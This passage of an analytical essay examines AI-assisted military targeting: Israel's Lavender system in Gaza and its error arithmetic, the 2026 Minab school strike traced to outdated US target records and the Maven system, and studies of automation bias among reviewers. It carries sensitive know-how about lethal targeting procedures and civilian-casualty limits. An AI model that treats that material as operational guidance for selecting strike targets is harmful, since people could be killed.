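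In the statement, the military also says that officers use several methods to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it does not carry out strikes when the information available beforehand indicates that the harm would be excessive. Most of the weapons are precision-guided, and aircraft systems calculate where to release the rest. The military says Hamas puts its fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools and uses civilians as shields. It rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says it investigates exceptional incidents.

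Other evidence agrees with parts of this. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that Lavender was one of several databases listing the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. But a database can contain ratings, and in a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, described a system that produced them. He said the software found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and people made the final decisions. He didn't name Lavender, but his account is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives.

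At least eight officers told Kingsley that human checks varied from unit to unit. Some units accepted a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

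In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use advice from algorithms, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing only the Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The three officers in Kingsley's report are evidence that at least some units required very little checking, so the footnote probably goes too far if it means that such reviews didn't happen. But it usefully corrects the idea that every unit worked as B. described.

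Its second point is stronger, and B.'s account supports it. He said the army adopted the short reviews as a protocol after deciding that Lavender was usually right. If so, commanders knew the reported error rate and chose to accept it. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target may have been following procedure rather than trusting the machine too much.

### Named fighters and total deaths

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an internal Israeli military intelligence database of named fighters. As of May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Those fighters made up 17 percent of the total, so the news organisations inferred that 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect.

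The inference counts everyone who isn't on the list as a civilian, although some fighters must have died without Israeli intelligence identifying them. If 5,000 did, the civilian share would be 74 percent. The share could also be higher than inferred, because the list may include civilians whom intelligence staff mistook for fighters, and the ministry's total may be too low. A household survey published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026 estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, far more than the ministry had counted four months later.

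Other estimates use the age and sex of the dead to infer how many of the men were civilians. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* warns that each step of such models depends on contestable assumptions, and that the uncertainty carries into the next. The database at least starts from names, which come from the side with a reason to count as many fighters as it can. But its total covers deaths from every kind of attack, so it can't show how accurate Lavender or Gospel was. No official inquiry with access to those systems appears to have published findings by October 2026.

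### Classifier error, threshold and permitted deaths

Civilians could die because the classifier rated them wrongly, because commanders lowered the threshold, or because the rules allowed officers to kill them alongside a real fighter. These causes can account for very different numbers of deaths. In a hypothetical case, a force flags 1,000 men, 90 percent of them correctly, and bombs each one at home, killing him and the six civilians around him. The wrong flags lead to 700 civilian deaths, counting the 100 misidentified men and the 600 people around them, while another 5,400 civilians die alongside real fighters.

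| Case | Men struck | Civilians among those men | Others killed | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Perfect classifier, so only the fighters are struck | 900 | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Lower threshold, with 75% flagged correctly | 2,000 | 500 | 12,000 | 12,500 |
| Original list, but men struck only when alone | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

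A perfect classifier would reduce civilian deaths by about 11 percent, while striking the men only when they are alone would reduce those deaths by 98 percent. Striking only then is unrealistic, because a force would find far fewer chances to strike. The real number of people in each house also varied widely. Even so, the reported 10 percent error rate can explain only a small part of the civilian deaths in strikes like these.

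The causes also affect one another. The threshold fell because commanders demanded more targets, and the high limit on civilian deaths let officers bomb people at home as soon as the software found them there. B. said that when the limit dropped from 15 to five, attacking became "really difficult", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was in it.

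## The Minab school strike and outdated target records

Software can process its data correctly and still contribute to a disastrous strike if the data are years out of date. This appears to have happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The two-storey school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the provincial governor put the time of the strike at around 10:45 a.m. that Saturday, about an hour after the bombing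 of Iran began.

### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

Bloomberg reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. A UN fact-finding mission put the total at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, but Military Times reported at least 168 deaths in total. Someone may have confused the total with the number of children.

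In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that every death toll came from the Iranian government and didn't match the number of graves. Six months later, Reuters still credited its figure of more than 150 to Iranian officials. The exact toll is uncertain, but no official American count contradicts reports that well over a hundred children died.

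Within a week of the strike, two US officials told Reuters they suspected US forces were responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary military finding that US forces were responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike.

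The Pentagon has not published the result. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Centcom's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence review is separate from the general's investigation.

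Senior Pentagon officials then planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. On 22 November the military had still given no cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an Atlantic article. So most of what is known about the American side comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office.

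In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had aimed at the school building and that the attack was a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, the planners had two faulty inputs, an outdated label for the building and an unverified report about a person. The mission called the attack reckless, meaning it thought the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

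### How the school stayed on the target list

The US military keeps standing lists of possible targets for wars it might fight. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and agencies and commands must keep the intelligence filed under it current, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on a Washington Post report. The main database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

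The changes in Minab were visible from above. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

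At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, which still described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

One reason the records were out of date may be that few people were checking them. Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database and had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that when the agency's data on a target are old, intelligence officers should update them with new imagery from its sister agency for maps and satellite pictures. But staff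 had reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which left more files to review.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the painted playground had appeared. Anyone who looked closely at it should have seen a school, or at least doubted that the building was part of the base. Either the image was too poor to show these features, or nobody examined it to check what the building was.

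Several later checks could have caught the error. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. It isn't clear whether Centcom requested it. Human reviewers would also normally check planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it. The sources said that ignoring the warnings had directly contributed to the strike.

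No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. Hegseth had cut the teams that do this work across the Pentagon by about 90 percent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Their reviews were not compulsory but had become routine after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. The reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which might have identified the school, since it had a website, but it is unclear whether a review would have prevented the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among the improvements US forces had made to their targeting in recent years.

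### What part AI played

In March, many critics blamed AI for the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign rejected this. They blamed the people who compile target lists, saying they had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can process far more information than people can, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

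Later evidence strongly supports the first part of this argument. The building's record was out of date by about 2017, the year Project Maven began, so targeting software did not create the error. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, likewise told Military Times that the strike was "almost definitely" an attack on coordinates that people had supplied.

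The claim that AI would have caught the error is much weaker. Centcom was already using AI-enabled software, which didn't prevent the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had entered the school site into the Maven Smart System under its old label and that the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Software could have compared the images or searched the web, but so could a person, and there is no public evidence that anyone had set Maven to do either for targets already in the database. Albergotti's sources also spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before the officials running the inquiry had talked to reporters.

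Those officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of listing proposed targets and matching them to an operation's aims from hours to several minutes. The officials also blamed overreliance on AI, as some Centcom staff had expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

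Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right as a matter of contract, but if operators believed the program would warn them about old records, the lack of a warning would have made an outdated record look reliable.

This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that officers ignored the software's warnings. The alerts may have appeared in the program that analysts use to build target files, while the operators who expected a warning were looking at Maven. Or the two groups of sources may disagree about what happened. The difference matters because better software would help staff who never saw a warning, but it would take a rule to stop officers from dismissing one.

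A slower campaign might have spared the school. Checking one site against a recent image takes minutes, and CNN's sources described officers skipping checks to save time. But more time alone might not have been enough, since the record had survived several reviews over the years. Without Maven, staff might also have prepared a shorter list for the first day, and the school might not have been on it. So AI probably made the error harder to catch, though the demand for speed came from the administration. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned more generally that human approval may not guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

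Some researchers took neither view. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, said in comments reported by TRT World that AI might have failed to recognise the school and labelled it a military target, and that nobody could rule this out yet. Later reporting makes this unlikely, because the military label was years old. But Jones was right that outsiders can't determine how much AI was to blame without the military's records.

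Reports conflict on what Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, does. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Claude may have moved the school up the list if it helped to rank the targets, but it may never have handled the Minab file if it only summarised documents. Centcom declined to say whether AI had any role.

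The target's file could settle much of this. It should show when staff last confirmed the building's use, who approved the target and whether anyone requested vetting. A record of what Maven displayed would show whether the software ranked the site highly and whether a warning appeared.

### Correct reasoning from an old record

An outdated target record can lead to a strike on a school even if every later step follows correctly from it. Suppose the record still describes the school as a naval headquarters, and planners ask for the targets whose loss would do most to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Software would put the building near the top of the list, and the program that matches weapons to targets would propose a missile that can destroy a two-storey building. The collateral damage estimate would forecast few civilian deaths because it counts the people inside as naval staff,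 and a draft legal justification would describe a lawful attack on a military objective. The missile would then hit the building it was aimed at and kill children inside.

Testers wouldn't find this fault by measuring the missile's accuracy or the software's skill at recognising objects. They would have to measure how many records are still true. In a simple model, a fixed share of sites, c, changes use each year, and nobody updates the records:

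share of records still correct after t years = (1 − c)^t

If 1 percent of sites change use each year, 68 of every 1,000 records are wrong after seven years without an update, and 182 are wrong after 20. Most of those sites would not become schools, but if only one in ten became a civilian place with people in it, a force that struck all 1,000 would hit about seven such places after seven years and 18 after 20. The real rate of change is unknown and presumably varies a lot, since an office or barracks on the edge of a town is more likely to change use than a missile silo.

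The age of a record is useful only if someone can see it. A 95 percent confidence score that a building is a headquarters could have been well calibrated when an analyst entered it in 2012, but it is misleading if the software still displays it in 2026. The software could lower the score as the record ages, or display the date of the last check next to the score.

### What an automated cross-check could find

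After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One anonymous source familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Palantir hasn't published how many outdated records the function misses or how often it flags sound ones.

The simplest check, which needs no AI, flags any target whose last verification is older than a set limit, such as one year. It would have flagged Minab if staff had recorded the date honestly, but it can miss an outdated record if a reviewer opens the file, changes nothing and resets the date. Staff had reviewed this building several times, so its file might have looked fairly recent.

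Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, so this check would probably have worked. It would do worse for a clinic that opened last month or a building where displaced families are sheltering, which may not be listed. The software might also have ignored the school if its map marker had been 100 yards off, because the marker could then have fallen inside the base. Matching by name is unreliable too, since English-language news reports alone spell the school's name at least three ways.

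Public information can also support the wrong conclusion. Zand said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel. A program that found this link might treat it as confirmation of the military label, although a school for their children is still a civilian object. An enemy could also add fake schools to an online map to protect its bases. Planners therefore can't remove flagged sites automatically, and a person has to check each one.

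Even if nobody has listed a site, software can compare fresh satellite images of it with older ones and mark new walls, entrances or playgrounds. The comparison has to start from the image that justified the original label. Comparing a 2026 image of Minab with one from 2019 might have shown almost no change, because the playground was already there in 2019. Even with the right image, the software would miss a change of use that left the outside of the building alone, such as the conversion of a barracks into a student hostel.

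Linking the databases would have brought up the analyst's 2019 note. It was probably the best evidence the Americans had, because the analyst had looked at this site and understood what had changed. A language model could search thousands of such notes for remarks that contradict a target's label. It would find nothing for sites that no analyst had questioned, and it could overlook a vague remark such as "new construction on the north side".

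False alarms should be manageable for planned targets. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and a combined check flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the sound ones. Analysts would have to examine 59 sites, about 50 of them sound. At half an hour per site, ten analysts could finish in about three hours. That is little extra work for a list that a force has years to prepare, and a false alarm only delays a strike. The check would still miss one outdated site, so it can't replace a person who asks what each building is used for now.

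A check also has no effect if officers can dismiss its warnings, as CNN's sources say they did before the war. A stricter system would keep a target off the strike list until a named analyst had confirmed from recent evidence what the site was being used for. Commanders would probably want to override this rule for urgent targets, but that exception would hardly apply to a building that had stood in the same place for years.

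## What human reviewers do with machine recommendations

A person who reviews a machine's output can trust it too little or too much. The conflicting accounts of the Minab strike describe officers who dismissed the software's warnings and staff who relied on the software to warn them.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A reviewer who sees no warning next to a target may not check whether the building has become a school.

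Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. A reviewer loses a military target by rejecting a correct nomination and may kill people by rejecting a correct warning that would have protected them.

The same reviewer can approve wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer who can't tell which are wrong approves 90 percent of everything. On average, the reviewer approves 90 wrong recommendations and rejects 90 right ones. A more suspicious reviewer who approves only 80 percent approves 80 wrong ones but rejects 180 right ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, reviewers need some way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, such as a recent photograph or a second source.

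In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgment. Their one-sentence account doesn't explain why. If the crew saw the correct information and disbelieved it, that was algorithm aversion, but if they misread it, more trust in the system wouldn't have helped.

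During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe how an error in an automated aid led to further human and machine failures. Units used the automated settings by default, which made the problem worse. An operator who follows such a default may be obeying the unit's procedures, so training individuals to be more sceptical might not have prevented the accidents.

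### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on military reviewers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had answered the same survey in 2022. Like the cadets, the civilians had attended university. They were all 25 or younger, and the cadets' average age was about 22.

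Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, five easy and five hard. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and parts of it were hidden. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from what the survey called an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

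In the hard rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by eye. The researchers therefore measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easy rounds.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
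| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, among wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they make the risk of following wrong advice look about half as large as it was. The adjusted figures come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, and they account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. By this measure, civilians followed wrong advice nearly one time in five and cadets about one time in twelve.

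Kahn and colleagues call the 44.4 and 45.1 percent "algorithm aversion", but the figures seem to include many trials in which cadets had no reason to change their answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials would have had it. The reported total is 516, which suggests that it includes trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

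By a rough estimate, cadets rejected correct advice in about 30 trials, not 229. About half of the 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time. If their first answers in the test were equally good, the advice confirmed about 199 of them and contradicted 59. Cadets changed their answer after correct advice 29 times, so they rejected it in about 30 of those 59 cases. That is still a high rejection rate, and the true number could be quite different if time pressure made the first answers worse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore weaker than the percentages suggest.

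The gap in automation bias between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, even bad advice. The gap remained in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't seem to explain all of it. Cadets also knew more about AI and were less likely to think it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped, but they can't show this because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point.

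Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 percent). This description made almost no difference among the comparable civilians. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human mattered little in either group, so some of what the study calls automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

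The participants were students looking at simple drawings, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Of the cadets invited, 45 percent finished the survey, which earned them a small course bonus. Chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this didn't affect the aircraft task, but it could have changed how people regard advice labelled "AI". The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answer. So the experiment provides no evidence on whether cadets would notice an old target record that the software had failed to flag.

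### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden. The survey tested the idea that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it about right.

The results followed this curve, but the differences were small. In the researchers' model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice 20 percent of the time. This rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The measure of background included coding experience, use of common applications, how much people had heard about AI, and two quiz questions. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both questions completely correctly, so the top of the scale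 included very few real experts.

The survey measured how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. A person who switches 25 percent of the time isn't necessarily more biased than one who switches 16 percent, since the extra switches might have corrected mistakes. The survey therefore shows that background affects willingness to take AI advice, but it's weaker evidence that experts use the advice better.

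Other factors had effects of a similar size. People switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and those who had done well in practice switched slightly less often. People followed human advisers more often than AI ones when the advisers had been extensively tested, but they preferred the AI when the advisers were still in training. A commander who describes a new program as "still learning" may therefore make staff less cautious than expected.

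### Random advice on whether to kill

Participants deferred to the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online that they were operating an armed drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian and shown for two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were.

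After participants made an initial identification, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants then made the identification again and chose whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online, and they changed their decision about killing at similar rates. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

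In rounds where the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell from 72 percent before its advice to 54 percent after it in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 percent online, which is worse than chance. This can happen because the first answers were right more often than not. In 100 online disagreements, the participant would have been right at first, and the robot wrong, about 65 times. Deferring to the robot therefore replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

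Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random and gave them no information. In a real strike, doubt might be an analyst's only reason to ask for another drone pass. If software repeats the analyst's mistake, it may remove that doubt without adding any evidence.

The contrast with the cadets arises partly because Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of disagreements, which gives a much higher figure than a share of all trials. The tasks also differed, since participants in the easy aircraft rounds could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but in the drone task the symbol had vanished and people had to rely on memory. Those who changed their answer were about 50 percent confident at first, compared with about 66 percent for those who kept it.

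Reviewers of real targets also differ in how much they can check. An analyst who can zoom in on a suspected tank has something to check, as the cadets did. An officer who sees only that software has given a man a high rating is closer to the drone participants, and has even less to go on if he hasn't seen the phone data behind the rating.

The drone study is still poor evidence of how often soldiers would defer to a machine. Its participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble military procedure. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague. The experiment does show that grave imagined consequences and an explicit warning don't stop people from following useless advice when they are unsure.

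### What officers say about trust

Surveys of officers are more reassuring, because they measure what people say about AI. Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Lushenko varied features such as the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and civilian casualties, and asked how much the officers trusted it.

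On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control or international rules applied. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had already reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a strong adversary.

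These preferences are sensible, but the scenarios told the officers how precise each system was. A reviewer usually has to rely on a developer's claim or a score on the screen, and that score can be badly wrong. An officer who trusts more accurate systems more would have trusted the Air Force program far too much, because it reported a higher accuracy than it had.

People may also underestimate how much advice affects them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could judge right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following the robot's advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as wanting fewer deaths. Those reasons may be sincere, but a person can find a good reason for a choice after someone else recommends it. Armed forces therefore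 need to ask officers how they decided and also compare decisions made with and without the advice.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Whether a reviewer improves on the machine depends partly on which of them is better at the task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used civilian tasks.

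The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" compared results across different tasks by expressing each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a target.

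The average hides a large split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used three tasks, two of which came out in opposite ways:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
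|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

This is fairly good news for image analysts, if the pattern carries over to military work. Analysts did much better than the software in the 2024 figures for Maven, so they should be able to add a lot. It's less encouraging for a junior officer who reviews ratings of people based on data he doesn't understand. As the software improves, it may also overtake reviewers who used to do better.

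Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer's value in targeting, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 900 are right, and a reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. Approving everything would be right 900 times and the reviewer is right 860 times, so the reviewer makes things worse by the usual measure. But the reviewer also prevents 60 wrong strikes, and a commander could reasonably accept losing 100 real targets in exchange, especially if the force can look at them again the next day.

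### A better machine and a less careful reviewer

Improving the software may also make reviewers less careful. In another invented case, the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, so 50 get through. Developers then halve the number of wrong recommendations to 50. The reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, relax and catch only a fifth of them, so 40 get through. Halving the software's errors has reduced wrong approvals by only 20 percent.

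The general formula is:

wrong recommendations approved = wrong recommendations made × (1 − share caught)

A smaller improvement in the software could make the outcome worse. If developers reduce the errors from 100 to 70 and the reviewers still become less attentive and catch only a fifth, 56 wrong recommendations get through, six more than before. At that catch rate, the software has to make fewer than 63 errors for the change to reduce the number that get through. A test of the software alone would show an improvement in both cases.

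The best evidence for this kind of relaxation comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote. The review reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the idea that a long run of good advice makes people less vigilant. It doesn't show how much less they would catch after an improvement like the one in the example, and steady accuracy isn't quite the same as higher accuracy. A system that is right 80 percent of the time every day might get less scrutiny than one that varies between 70 and 99 percent.

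Wartime accounts fit this idea but don't measure it. B. said the 20-second reviews he described in Gaza were army protocol, so they aren't evidence that individual reviewers had become less careful. Kahn and colleagues warn that a force can rely too much on AI because its procedures require that reliance, even if no individual is biased.

The West Point experiment couldn't test whether reviewers check less carefully when software is more reliable, because the advice was equally unreliable throughout and the experiment lasted only ten rounds. Testing this would take weeks. Researchers could give one group of trained analysts software that is wrong 10 percent of the time and another group software that is wrong 5 percent of the time, then compare the share of errors each group catches. No such trial with military reviewers seems to be public.

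### Training and design measures

Armed forces have promised training before anyone has shown which kind works. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results make such training reasonable to try. To show whether it works, an experiment would have to train some soldiers and not others, then measure how many wrong recommendations each group approved. It should also count how many correct recommendations each group rejected, since training that only made soldiers more suspicious would lead them to reject more of these.

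Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, even though an explanation should help a reviewer judge the machine's reasons. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same papers, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. Without that feedback, people may be unable to tell whether an explanation is good or just sounds good.

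The reanalysis compares separate studies, which also differed in other ways, so it can't show that feedback caused the improvement. If it did, the lack of feedback in targeting would be a serious problem. A reviewer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the house, and in Gaza the Israeli army reportedly stopped checking the results of many strikes on junior targets. Reviewers could get some of this feedback by practicing on old cases with known answers, but only if investigators established those answers from evidence the software hadn't used.

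Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. They suggest that a military system might require a period of deliberation before it shows its recommendation, or show it only when the user asks. But in their own study, participants had already studied the image for as long as they liked and given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. An independent first answer probably helps more if the reviewer has to record the evidence for it and can look at that evidence again.

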